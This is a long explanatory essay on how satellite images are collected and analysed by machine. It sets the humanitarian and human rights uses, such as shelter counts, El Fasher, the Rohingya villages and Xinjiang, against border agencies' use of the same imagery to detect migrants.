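# Satellite Imagery, Automated Analysis and the Surveillance of Migrants and Dissidents

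## How satellite images are taken, sold and analysed by machine

Earth-observation satellites photograph land and sea. Public agencies operate some of them and release the images for free, while private companies operate several hundred more and sell theirs. There are too many images for people to search by eye, so customers increasingly use software, usually a neural network trained on examples to recognise boats, shelters, vehicles or fresh tracks from above. Relief organisations and human rights investigators use this software to find displaced people and document attacks on them. Border agencies, armies and security services use the same images, and often the same kind of software, to find people crossing a border without permission or hiding from a government.

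Much of the argument between these users depends on how small an object a satellite can record, how often it passes overhead, how long the picture takes to arrive, and how much skill the analysis requires.

### Optical, radar and thermal sensors

An optical sensor is a telescope with a digital detector behind it. It records reflected sunlight, usually in near infrared as well as visible colours. The images look like ordinary photographs, so they are the easiest kind for a newcomer to read. The sensor needs daylight and a clear sky. Most optical satellites also cross a given place at about the same hour each time, because their orbits keep pace with the sun. *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025) gives 10:30 a.m. local time for Sentinel-2, the European Union's optical satellites, whose images are free. These satellites do not photograph a boat that leaves a beach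 after dark and lands before dawn.

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses down and to one side and records the echoes. Microwaves pass through cloud and the radar needs no sunlight, so it works in all weathers, day and night, as the European Space Agency's *Ariane 6 launches Sentinel 1D* (2025) notes. On its own, an antenna small enough to launch would blur everything within several kilometres into one spot. A processor therefore combines the echoes recorded along a long stretch of the orbit as if one enormous antenna, the "synthetic aperture", had received them.

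In the other direction, away from the satellite's path, sharpness depends on the range of frequencies in the pulse. The smallest separation the radar can resolve along its line of sight is c / 2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Fox and Lion's *ICEYE unveils Gen5 radar satellite with resolution as fine as 11 cm* (2026) reports that the newest design from ICEYE, a Finnish company, offers any customer 1,200 megahertz of bandwidth and images as fine as 16 cm, and offers governments 1,800 megahertz and images as fine as 11 cm. The formula gives 12.5 cm and 8.3 cm. Both distances are longer on the ground because the radar views it at a slant, but 50% more bandwidth still reduces the smallest separation by about a third.

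A radar image maps echoes and takes practice to read. Calm water deflects the pulse away from the satellite and appears black, while a steel hull returns a strong echo and appears as a bright spot. Rubber, canvas and human bodies return much weaker echoes than steel, so a radar image with 16 cm pixels shows a rubber boat less clearly than a photograph with pixels of the same width.

Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, by day or by night. *Earth Observation for Border Management* (2025), by Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, gives their typical resolution as 30 to 100 metres and lists detecting people at night among their uses. That resolution is too coarse for a satellite to detect one person. A person seen from above covers perhaps 0.15 square metres and the smallest of those pixels covers 900, so one body contributes about one part in six thousand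 of what the pixel records. Drones and aircraft fly low enough to detect a person's heat. A satellite might detect a fire, a ship's engine or a large camp.

Some satellites carry radio receivers instead of cameras. *Satellite and aerial surveillance for migration*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, describes companies that use constellations of tiny satellites to locate ships by their radio emissions, including ships that have switched off their identity broadcasts. The same receivers can pick up satellite phones, which may be the only phones that work on a boat far from shore.

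### Resolution, revisit and delay

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and finer pixels mean less ground covered. Vantor, the American firm called Maxar until 2025, flies six WorldView Legion satellites that record a strip 10 km wide in pixels of 34 cm, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a university guide. Sentinel-2 records a strip 294 km wide in pixels of 10 metres. Both strips are about 29,400 pixels across, so the two instruments collect similar amounts of data per line, but Sentinel-2 spreads it over a strip 29 times as wide.

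Advertised resolution can be finer than what a satellite measures. The Legion satellites are described as "30 cm-class", but their black-and-white channel has a resolution of 34 cm and their colour pixels are 1.36 metres wide. Software blends the two into a sharp colour picture. The "15 cm HD" images that the reseller SkyFi offers are 30 cm images after further processing, which can make edges easier to read but adds no new measurement of the ground. Trade reporting can also get resolution figures wrong. Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026) gives 30 cm for the Pelican satellites of the American company Planet Labs, but the company's *Redefining High-Resolution Tasking With Pelican and Tasking Credits* gives 50 cm for the first generation.

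Revisit is the time between two chances to photograph the same place. A chance may not produce a picture, because cloud may cover the target and a high-resolution satellite photographs only what someone has ordered, which the industry calls tasking. Vantor's fleet can return to a place up to 15 times a day, but the American defence contractor L3Harris, in its description of the Legion satellites, says this figure applies to areas of high demand. It gives the fleet's daily capacity as more than 6 million square kilometres, about 4% of the Earth's land. A stretch of desert that no customer has asked about may go a long time without being photographed at high resolution.

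Images reach customers after a delay, called latency, because the satellite has to pass within range of a ground station and the raw data need processing. On its *Gen-3* product page, BlackSky, another American operator, promises results in as little as 60 minutes. ICEYE (2025) announced that its fourth-generation satellites can accept an order, take the image and send it down within a single pass. Planet's Pelicans carry a processor that analyses images in orbit, so the satellite can transmit a list of changes instead of the full picture. This cuts the wait from hours to minutes, according to The Next Web's *Planet Labs is not selling satellite images* (2026).

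A delay of minutes in receiving an image matters for some targets and hardly at all for others. An inflatable boat making 6 knots travels 11 km in an hour, so if its heading is unknown, searchers with an hour-old image have to cover a circle of nearly 390 square kilometres. A camp of shelters will normally be where it was the day before.

### Who supplies the pictures

The largest free source is Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. Its Sentinel-2 satellites photograph each place about every five days at a resolution of 10 metres. Its Sentinel-1 radar satellites cover a strip 250 km wide at a resolution of 5 by 20 metres, according to the Austrian mapping firm EOX. ESA opened the newest radar satellite's data to everyone in April 2026, and its *Sentinel-1D user data opening and future plans* gives a six-day interval for the pair now in service. But Exterra JSC's *Europe’s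 Copernicus Radar Constellation Reaches Full Strength With Sentinel-1D Activation* (2026) reports coverage as often as daily for priority areas such as Europe and every 12 days for most other land, so free radar coverage is least frequent over many of the places that people flee from.

Commercial firms sell sharp images, frequent images or both. Planet photographs the Earth's entire land surface every day at 3.7 metres with more than 200 small satellites. By May 2026 it also had nine of its sharper Pelican satellites in orbit, out of a planned 32. It has since started building a 30 cm version in Berlin, and the first launch from that factory is due in early 2027 (Euronews, *Planet Labs opens Berlin satellite factory*, 2026). Vantor already offers 30 cm images. It plans a second fleet at 40 cm that could return to any place every 15 minutes, with the first satellites in 2027, and a third at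 20 cm from 2029 (Via Satellite, *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits*, 2026). The frequent satellites would spot something of interest and direct the sharp ones to it, which is called tipping and cueing. In radar, Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), presenting ICEYE's work, counted 72 launches by June and advertised five to ten visits a day anywhere on Earth.

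Non-Western satellites also supply high-resolution images. A catalogue from the reseller Geopera lists Chinese, South Korean and Turkish satellites with resolutions of 42 to 50 cm, and lists the Chinese Jilin-1 constellation as the cheapest on the market. Buyers can also get older images. NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) describes a Vantor archive that goes back to 1999 and holds more than 125 petabytes, so an analyst who learns now that a camp existed in 2014 may be able to obtain a picture of it.

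### What fits in a pixel

Dividing an object's length and width by the image's resolution gives its size in pixels. A standing adult seen from above is about 50 cm across the shoulders and 30 cm from chest to back, and so covers 1.7 by 1 pixels at 30 cm resolution, or in practice 2 by 1. At the same resolution, a square tent 4 metres wide covers 13 by 13 pixels, and an inflatable boat 10 metres long and 3 wide covers 33 by 10. The table gives the same calculation for coarser images.

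| Width of one pixel | Typical source | Adult from above | 4 m tent | 10 m inflatable boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | Sharpest commercial optical class | 2 × 1 pixels | 13 × 13 pixels | 33 × 10 pixels |
| 50 cm | Planet's first Pelicans | 1 × 1 pixel | 8 × 8 pixels | 20 × 6 pixels |
| 3.7 m | Planet's daily coverage | 1% of a pixel | 1 × 1 pixel | 3 × 1 pixels |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | 0.15% of a pixel | 16% of a pixel | 30% of a pixel |

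About 170 pixels are more than enough to tell a tent from a rock, and more than 300 will show a boat's outline and perhaps whether it is crowded. Two pixels show only that something is there. Frontex says that images with a resolution finer than 1 metre allow individuals to be identified, but this can only mean noticing that a person is present, because a face is about half a pixel wide even in the sharpest commercial photograph. Analysts often count people by their shadows. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, an adult 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow of 2.9 metres, which is ten pixels long in a 30 cm image.

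At 10-metre resolution, the boat covers less than a third of one pixel and blends with the water around it. If it lies across two pixels, each contains even less of it. Software can sometimes flag such a pixel as brighter than its neighbours, but a breaking wave can also brighten a pixel. The free images are therefore useful for following the growth of a large camp but poor for finding a small boat.

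### From picture to list of objects

To prepare an image for analysis, software corrects it for the satellite's viewing angle and the shape of the terrain, so that every pixel has a latitude and longitude. It then masks out cloud and cuts the scene into tiles, because a neural network takes in only a small picture at a time. A Legion scene 10 km square holds about 865 million pixels, or some 3,400 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, each 174 metres across on the ground. In practice the tiles overlap, so that a tent on the edge of one falls wholly inside another, and a later step deletes duplicate detections.

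Developers must train the network before it can analyse a tile. People draw a box or an outline around every tent, boat or vehicle in a set of sample images. The training program repeatedly compares the network's output with these labels and adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the difference. The developers hold back some labelled images to test the result. Because a network learns from the examples it gets, one trained on rows of white relief tents in a desert may miss shelters of branches and plastic sheet under trees, even though an analyst would call both shelters.

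For each tile, the trained network lists the objects it detects, with a position, a category and a score between 0 and 1 for each. The user chooses the score above which a detection counts. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, while a higher one raises precision, the share of its detections that are real. Precision is hard to maintain when searching a large area. If a scene of 3,400 tiles contains one camp of 20 tents, a detector that finds all 20 but also reports a false tent in one of every hundred tiles will return 34 false tents along with the real ones. ICEYE advertises better than 90% accuracy for a product that detects ships, aircraft and vehicles in its radar images, but its announcement does not give separate figures for recall and precision, which a buyer would need.

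Ships found by radar can also be checked against their own broadcasts. Larger ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed so that others can avoid them. The newest Sentinel-1 satellites carry AIS receivers as well as radar. Software finds ships in the radar image by looking for spots much brighter than the surrounding water, works out where each broadcasting ship was when the image was taken, and pairs the two lists. The pairing is approximate. A ship at 12 knots covers 1.85 km in five minutes, so an old broadcast has to be projected forward, and radar shows a moving ship some distance from its true position. Detections that match no broadcast are called "dark" vessels. Frontex recommends comparing the two lists to flag uncooperative vessels for interception.

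The term "dark" means almost nothing for small craft, and it sounds like an accusation. International rules require a transponder on passenger ships and on ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages. Rubber boats don't carry one. Frontex itself lists innocent reasons why a larger vessel may be missing from the record, such as a broken transponder or gaps in receiver coverage.

Change detection compares images of one place at different dates. The simple method aligns two images and subtracts one from the other, but a different sun angle, a rainstorm or a harvest also changes the pixels, so newer systems train a network on labelled pairs to ignore such differences. Radar can detect subtler changes by comparing the phase of each echo, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. An undisturbed surface gives almost the same pattern of phases each time the satellite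 passes through the same spot. Tyres pressing into sand disrupt that pattern even where the two images look equally bright, so fresh tracks show up as a line. Tolpekin and colleagues list this method, coherent change detection, among the uses of ICEYE's satellites. It requires the satellite to repeat its orbit very closely, and ICEYE has designed its fifth generation of satellites to pass over a place every day from the same angle.

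Software can count shelters by adding up its detections, but estimating how many people live in them is harder. Imagine a camp of 1,000 shelters with five people in each, and a detector that finds 900. Assuming four people per shelter gives an estimate of 3,600, and assuming six gives 5,400, while the true figure is 5,000. The assumption about household size, which satellites cannot check, affects the estimate more than the 100 missed shelters do.

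### What pretrained models change

Until a few years ago, a group that wanted a tent detector had to label thousands of tents and employ someone who could train a network. Pretrained Earth-observation models reduce both the labelling and the expertise needed. Their developers take huge numbers of unlabelled satellite images, hide parts of each, and train a network to fill in what is missing. To do this well, the network has to learn a good deal about roads, fields, roofs and water. A user can then adapt it to a new task, often with hundreds of labelled examples instead of thousands. IBM and NASA released one such model, Prithvi, in 2023.

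Prithvi was trained on free images with 30-metre pixels, which are suitable for mapping floods and crops but too coarse to show a tent. For finding shelters and boats, models trained on sub-metre images or ordinary photographs are more useful starting points. One example is Meta's Segment Anything (also 2023), which outlines whatever object a user clicks on. Someone with no machine-learning training can use it to trace a few hundred roofs in an afternoon, and the outlines can then serve as training labels.

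Models that answer questions in plain language can remove the training step altogether. The user supplies an image, asks how many boats are on the beach or what has changed since last month, and reads a written answer. General chat assistants can also write the code that cuts up a scene or matches ships with AIS data. Buying the image is becoming part of the same conversation. SkyFi says its service now connects to Claude and ChatGPT, and its guide *High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* introduces an assistant for finding, comparing and ordering images.

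A better model can extract more information from 13 by 13 pixels, but it still cannot recover a face that the sensor never recorded. Users also still need some labelled data, because without images that a person has checked, they cannot tell how often the model is wrong. A confidently worded answer gives less warning of errors than a column of scores. The people most likely to skip the check are probably those who could not do this analysis before the new tools, because they never had to build a test set to get a result.

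### One shelter detector, two users

Technology of this kind is dual-use, a term with two meanings. In general discussion, it means that something can be used for both good and harm. In trade law, including the European Union's 2021 export-control regulation, it means that something has both civilian and military uses. Border police are a civilian body, so software that helps them catch migrants may be dual-use in the general sense but not in the legal one.

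A detector for tents and makeshift shelters produces the same table of latitude, longitude, size, confidence score and date for every user. An aid planner who finds 200 new shelters can assume five people in each, allow the usual emergency minimum of 15 litres of water per person per day, and order 15,000 litres a day by truck. A border guard with the same 200 rows can see that the shelters stand 4 km from a fence and were absent last week, and can send a patrol. Both use the same network, trained on the same images. The planner may prefer a lower score threshold because she would rather send a truck to an empty field than miss a family, but the guard can lower it too.

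Privacy International notes that both border agencies and humanitarian organisations monitor the size of camps by satellite. It gives the example of Médecins Sans Frontières, which used such mapping to expand its work in northern Cameroon. Frontex recounts how satellite images with 30 cm resolution located migrant encampments in the hills around Melilla, a Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast. Spanish and Moroccan authorities used the images to prepare for attempts by large groups to rush the border fence, and aid groups used them to bring help to insanitary camps. Frontex took this account from European Space Imaging, a company that sells such images.

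## The humanitarian case for monitoring by satellite

Giving aid planners data on shelters is the simplest part of the humanitarian case. Relief and human rights groups also use satellites to record what happens in places that soldiers or officials keep them out of, and to establish when it happened in a way that a government will find hard to dispute later.

Sticher, Bara and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of the World Food Programme and UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, make this case in *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data*. They point out that most statistical research on war uses databases of killings compiled from news reports. Reporters go where editors are interested and where they can get in, so the databases are weakest on remote places and on harm that leaves few dead, such as the burning of houses whose owners have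 already fled. Satellites can photograph places that reporters cannot reach, and each image file records the time and position. The archives also preserve evidence of attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

Sentinel satellites follow a fixed schedule and Planet's provide daily coverage, so they collect images of places whether or not anyone is paying attention to them. This is much less true of the sharpest satellites, because what they capture depends on customers' orders.

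### Counting shelters for relief

When people arrive at a camp faster than anyone can register them, the agencies running it don't know how many vaccine doses to order or how many toilets to dig. Counting shelters in satellite images gives them a first estimate of the population. UNOSAT repeatedly counted shelters in Zaatari, the Jordanian camp for Syrian refugees that opened in 2012, and since 2011 a team at the University of Salzburg has counted dwellings for Médecins Sans Frontières.

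Much of the value of satellite monitoring comes from repeated counts. If a camp grows from 4,000 shelters to 5,500 in two months, a planner who assumes five people per shelter and one toilet for every 20 people will add 375 toilets. Even if her assumption about household size is wrong, the camp's population has still grown by 37.5% as long as the error is the same on both dates, and she can increase existing deliveries by that proportion.

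The Salzburg team's early software used rules. It grouped neighbouring pixels into objects and kept those with roughly the size, shape and brightness of a tent, and analysts then corrected the result by hand. *PulseSatellite* (2020) describes a mapping tool for UN analysts that uses a neural network instead of rules but still relies on analysts to correct it. A settlement can contain tens of thousands of structures, and marking them all by hand takes several days. The developers trained the network on images of 12 settlements that experts had already marked. On a new camp, the network marks the structures, an analyst corrects a sample of the image tiles, and the network trains again on the corrections. This retraining raised the completion rate, apparently the share of structures found, from 77.3% to 94.7%. The improvement depends on an analyst who can tell a shelter from an animal pen, and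 in a camp of 20,000 structures it would cut the number missed from about 4,500 to about 1,100.

Later work starts from bigger general models. *Leveraging Segment Anything Model in Identifying Buildings within Refugee Camps* (2024) applies Meta's model for outlining objects in images to camp buildings. *Estimating Displaced Populations from Overhead* (2020) estimates population directly from images, using a network trained on pictures of the Rohingya camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh and block-by-block population figures reported by the International Organization for Migration. The method needs headcounts for training and images with 10 cm pixels, which are sharper than commercial optical satellites supply. Cox's Bazar had headcounts because aid workers were already there, but estimates from above would help most in places without aid workers.

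### The siege and fall of El Fasher

The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health has done extensive work monitoring a single city. It opened in 2022 with $6 million of federal money, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*, and began by monitoring Ukraine. In May 2023, a month after war broke out between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), it started monitoring Sudan as well.

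Nathaniel Raymond, the lab's executive director, describes what followed in *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026) to a committee of the British parliament. By July 2023 his team had traced RSF arson across West Darfur and concluded that the attackers would eventually encircle El Fasher, where as many as 1.5 million people lived in the city and surrounding camps. That month he urged members of the UN Security Council to move peacekeepers up from South Sudan before the dry season made the roads passable for RSF pickup trucks, but the Council sent none. In January 2024 the lab turned down further State Department money so that it could publish its own warnings, and private donors paid for the Sudan work from then on.

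The lab's first independent report, on 16 April 2024, identified arson in nine villages west of El Fasher and declared that the siege had begun. allAfrica's *RSF Razed North Darfur Farming Communities to Induce Famine* reports that the lab eventually found 41 burned farming communities, all attacked between 31 March and 12 June 2024, and argued that the RSF meant to starve the city those communities fed. Software first flagged unusual heat in NASA satellite data and calculated an index of plant cover, and analysts then examined high-resolution images of the candidate villages.

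The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege, about one every nine days. In a typical report from September 2025, it counted more than 50 shell impacts in the Abu Shouk displacement camp in under two weeks and 190 new graves in a single cemetery in under six weeks, according to Radio Dabanga's *No safety or escape for civilians in North Darfur*. The lab thought the shelling figure was a serious undercount because the camp was so dense.

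The RSF took El-Fasher on 26 October 2025. Two days later the lab published an image of the maternity hospital showing new piles of white objects, each between 1.1 and 1.9 metres long, beside reddish patches of earth. At a resolution of 30 cm, a body of that length is four to six pixels long and about two wide, too few pixels to identify it as a body without context. The next day the World Health Organization announced that attackers had killed more than 460 patients and staff at the hospital, according to AFP's *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*.

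By December the team had searched about 700 square kilometres and marked 150 clusters of objects that it judged consistent with human remains. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) lists the criteria: the size of the objects, the date they appeared, and nearby red staining that later turned brown, as blood does. The analysts worked by eye, tagging piles and measuring them as they grew. They also matched images with videos that RSF fighters had posted. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) describes the best match, in which a video showed fighters executing ten detainees beside an earth wall north of the city, and a satellite image from the same day, 31 October, showed a pile of bodies in the same place and direction. By 28 November, 57 of the 150 clusters had disappeared. The team saw signs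 of burning at 20 sites.

The number of dead is much less certain. The lab wrote that its evidence could not yield a death toll, but also that the number of body-like objects was "likely in the tens of thousands", and these statements seem somewhat inconsistent. Six months later, Raymond testified that as many as 60,000 people had been killed, a figure based on ground sources, UN figures and Sudanese journalists as well as the clusters. Darfur's governor has said 27,000. The UN human rights office counted at least 6,000 in the first six days. If 60,000 bodies were spread over the 150 clusters, each would hold 400 on average, and a picture from above shows only the top of a pile. The images establish killing on a very large scale, but the higher totals depend mostly on the other sources.

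A year after El Fasher fell to the RSF, a Yale lab tried to measure how empty the city had become. It used a vegetation index, calculated as the near-infrared light a surface reflects minus the red light, divided by the sum of the two. Leaves absorb red and reflect near infrared, so the index rises where plants grow, and plants grow where people, animals and vehicles have stopped trampling them. Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026) reports that growth in early 2026, measured from free Sentinel-2 images, was 9.02% above the average for 2019 to 2023. A wet year would also raise the index, but rain should not differ much between neighbourhoods a few kilometres apart, so it probably does not explain why the increase ranged from 2.72% in the district where the remaining residents live to 13.38% in the south-east. Eight of the nine main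 markets showed no activity.

The lab's funding has been precarious. Its refusal of State Department money in 2024 evidently covered only Sudan, because the department was still paying for the Ukraine work when it withheld the funds in February 2025. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) that withholding the money might have compromised evidence of Russian war crimes. Donations kept the lab open, but in September 2025 its staff expected to continue only until January. It was still publishing in November 2026. In its 83rd situation report, the lab confirmed that Sudan's army, the RSF's enemy, had bombarded residential areas of El Nahud in West Kordofan. According to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026), the lab this time withheld the images and exact locations to protect civilians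 in the city.

### The burning of Rohingya villages

In August 2017, after an armed group attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's security forces began what they called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, home of the mostly Muslim Rohingya minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The government kept out most journalists and all UN investigators.

The first remote evidence came from fire detection, which is fully automatic. One of NASA's sensors records heat in pixels 375 metres wide. At an infrared wavelength of 4 micrometres, burning thatch at about 700°C radiates some 4,500 times as much as the same area of warm ground. A fire covering one thousandth of a pixel, or about 140 square metres, would therefore make the whole pixel more than five times as bright. This means the sensor can detect three or four burning houses, though it is far too coarse to detect a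 person. It cannot distinguish burning houses from a fire set by a farmer to clear a field, so UNOSAT's analysts compared sharp images from before and after and marked the destroyed settlements by hand.

These dates contradicted the government's account. Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, said on 19 September that there had been no clearance operations since 5 September. The UN's fact-finding mission, drawing on UNOSAT's work, reported in 2018 that a significant part of the burning came after 5 September. Sticher and colleagues have since compared the same records with a database of deaths. In the two worst-hit townships, every reported killing happened in the first week, so anyone relying on the death figures would conclude that the violence then subsided. The images show destruction continuing for at least six more months, as the authorities bulldozed burned villages and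 in some cases built security bases or housing for other communities on the sites.

Two satellite images of Chut Pyin, a village where attackers killed several hundred people, show that one part was destroyed and another left intact between December 2016 and April 2019. Rohingya lived in the destroyed part and ethnic Rakhine people in the intact part. The images are too far apart to date the attack and do not show who lived where, so investigators need other sources for both. Once they know both, the line between the ruined and untouched houses is strong evidence that the attackers chose their victims by ethnicity.

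### Detention sites in Xinjiang

From 2017 China detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in the western region of Xinjiang. Most outside estimates put the number at a million or more. Officials first denied that the camps existed and from late 2018 called them vocational training centres. Police followed foreign reporters who went to look.

Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek, working for BuzzFeed News in 2020, noticed that the satellite map of the Chinese company Baidu had blank tiles over known camps. They used software to find more blank tiles, which narrowed an area too large to search by hand to a list of places to check. The team then examined other suppliers' images of each place by eye, looking for perimeter walls, guard towers and fenced yards, and identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. It also interviewed more than two dozen former detainees,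 who could describe what happened inside.

Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives government funding and that Beijing regards as hostile, published a separate survey that September. He counted more than 380 suspected sites, including older ones that the authorities had enlarged. In December 2019 the head of Xinjiang's government said that all the trainees had "graduated", but Ruser found new construction at 61 sites in the year to July 2020. He also found about 70 sites where the authorities had removed fences or walls, which is more consistent with the official account. Eric Robinson and Sean Mann of the RAND Corporation then used satellite measurements of night-time light to track when sites came into use, a method that doesn't require an analyst to study each picture. A lit compound is probably occupied, but the measurements don't show who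 is inside or why.

### Whether the images protected anyone

The claim that satellite monitoring protects people is easy to defend for shelter counts. The organisation that receives the count also runs the clinics and water trucks, so it can use better information to improve aid directly. Human rights monitors, by contrast, have to persuade a government to act, and in the three cases above governments mostly did not.

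El Fasher is the hardest case for the idea that monitoring prevents atrocities. Raymond says he and his colleagues privately briefed British officials more than two dozen times. His testimony is one participant's account, written to hold the British government responsible, but the public record supports the main point because the lab announced the siege 18 months before the city fell. In January 2025 the United States declared that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur, and Yale Daily News' *Yale lab provides evidence for genocide determination in Sudan* (2025) credits the lab's work with supporting that finding. The massacre came nine months later, so ignorance does not explain why nobody stopped it.

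Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* reports that the RSF's commander announced an inquiry into his own troops after the images of October 2025 spread. The public anger also led fighters to post far fewer videos, and those that still appeared had lost nearly all their metadata. Researchers had relied on this footage to connect bodies with killers.

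In Xinjiang, satellite images helped to make the camps impossible to deny, and in December 2021 the United States passed a law banning most imports from the region. But in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report on Xinjiang by the UN's own human rights office. The Satellite Sentinel Project, an earlier effort in Sudan, used publicity to try to deter violence. Supporters of monitoring can fairly argue that an attack leaves no trace if a commander calls it off for fear of being watched, but this also means that nobody can count such attacks. There is therefore little evidence of deterrence, but good evidence that images preserve a record. In El Fasher, for example, 57 clusters of remains are no longer on the ground, but dated pictures of them still exist.

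### Satellite images as evidence in court

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the first time in its 80 years that the court had found a state guilty of genocide, according to AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). The judges ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely and to compensate them. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair.

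*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide keyed to the judgment's paragraphs, gives the judges' figure for villages partly or wholly destroyed as about 392. The UN fact-finding mission published the same number in 2018 from UNOSAT's analysis, so the judgment almost certainly uses a count that people made by comparing satellite images. The UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, the IIMM (2026), also shared satellite images and other geospatial data for the case, along with witness testimony and documents. CNI News' *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026) reports that Myanmar's lead counsel argued that the mission's reports fell short of the standard of proof. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) weighs the reports of the mission and the IIMM under the heading of third-party fact-finding.

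To find genocide, the International Court of Justice had to conclude that an intent to destroy the Rohingya was the only reasonable inference from Myanmar's conduct. The factors it lists as relevant to that inference include the burning and razing of Rohingya villages and the settling of other communities in their place. Satellite images can document both. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that the army had committed grave abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain its conduct. A burned village looks the same from above whichever explanation is true, so the majority needed other evidence, including evidence of killings, sexual violence and attacks on children.

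Prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used American aerial photographs to locate mass graves after the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. Defence lawyers objected that the United States would not disclose how it had taken or processed the photographs, and judges accepted them largely because exhumations and witnesses corroborated them. Commercial images avoid part of this difficulty, since the defence can usually buy the same file and have its own expert examine it. Forgery is a newer concern. Sticher and colleagues think the risk is low for researchers who obtain images from official providers, but they expect that realistic synthetic images could damage public trust and want a way to certify authentic ones.

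Courts that try individuals need to know who gave the order or lit the fire, and satellite images almost never show this. Uniforms and faces are too small to make out, and the satellite usually passes over after the event. In El Fasher, the researchers saw vehicles of types that the RSF uses beside 31 of the clusters, which suggests RSF involvement, but the stronger evidence is that the RSF had held the city since 26 October and that its men filmed themselves. Where territory changes hands, analysts also need records of who held it. Sticher and colleagues combined such records for Ukraine with radar change detection, which finds damaged buildings automatically. Newly damaged buildings appeared in 70.5% of the populated areas that Russia gained in the month it took them, against 43.9% of those that Ukraine regained. The radar data alone could not have shown that difference, and even the combined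 figures do not show who fired a particular shell.

Software that found and followed armed units in satellite images would help close this gap. Sticher and colleagues do not recommend public research on it because of the high risk of dual use, and they limit their own automated work to damage that has already happened.

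## The border agencies' case for monitoring by satellite

Border agencies want to find and follow people on the move, and they argue that this makes both migrants and citizens safer. Their case starts with the length of the coastline, which Frontex puts at more than 60,000 km for the European Union and 13,676 km for Greece alone. To keep one patrol boat for every 50 km, Greece would need 274 boats at sea at all times, and a fleet two or three times that size to allow for rest and repairs.

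Satellites cover the sea much faster than ships do. A ship doing 15 knots that can spot a rubber boat 5 km away on either side searches about 280 square kilometres an hour. It would need more than nine days to search a square of sea 250 km across, which a Sentinel-1 radar satellite records in under a minute. This comparison overstates the satellite's advantage, because its pixels are larger than a rubber boat and it may not return for days. But larger ships show up well, and an agency with few patrols can send those patrols towards anything unusual.

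The warning a satellite gives depends on the length of the crossing. A boat making 6 knots needs about 27 hours to cover the 300 km or so from Libya to the Italian island of Lampedusa, so an image that arrives an hour late still leaves a day to send a ship. The narrowest crossing from Turkey to the Greek island of Lesbos is about 10 km, which the same boat covers in under an hour, so an image of it at sea would arrive too late. Agencies therefore try to look earlier, at the beaches, camps and roads beyond their own border, an area they call the pre-frontier.

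The agencies add that detecting a vessel is useful whatever the people on board need or intend. They can send the position of a sinking dinghy to a rescue ship, and that of a freighter taking on cargo at an odd hour to customs officers.

### How the European service works

Frontex has run the Copernicus Border Surveillance Service for the European Commission since 2015. Frontex collects free Sentinel images, orders sharper optical and radar images from commercial suppliers, combines them with other information such as ship broadcasts, and sends the results to national border authorities as reports, maps and interactive tools. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) carries out much of the work at sea.

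The results go out through EUROSUR, the European Border Surveillance System, an information network that began operating in December 2013. Each participating country runs a national coordination centre, where its police, coast guard and navy share information, and the centres exchange reports with one another and with Frontex. The EU set up the network to detect and prevent illegal immigration and cross-border crime, and to help save migrants' lives. Frontex calls the products it distributes this way EUROSUR Fusion Services.

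One of these products, the Vessel Detection Service, flags ships that appear on radar but match no AIS broadcast. Others estimate a vessel's position some hours ahead, look for unusual behaviour such as two ships meeting in open water, and forecast the weather. The position estimates matter most for rescue, because they shrink the area searchers have to cover.

Frontex runs a coastal monitoring service for the pre-frontier, using frequent optical images of North African beaches to spot dinghies before they leave. An inflated boat on sand is easy to see in a 30 cm image taken in daylight, but the service will miss a crew that inflates its boat after dark. Frontex says the service enables "early intervention", which in practice must mean that the coastal state's own forces stop the boat, because European officers have no powers on its beaches.

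### The rescue off Libya

Frontex mentions one rescue three times in its 2025 report. On 6 October 2015 staff in its Situation Centre, working with EMSA, saw several small boats on a satellite scan of waters near the Libyan coast. They told the Italian authorities, who alerted the *Cavour*, the flagship of an EU naval force in the area. Frontex (2015) announced three days later that rescuers had saved more than 370 people. EMSA (2015) gave the same account in its newsletter, but both agencies helped to run the service, so neither account is independent.

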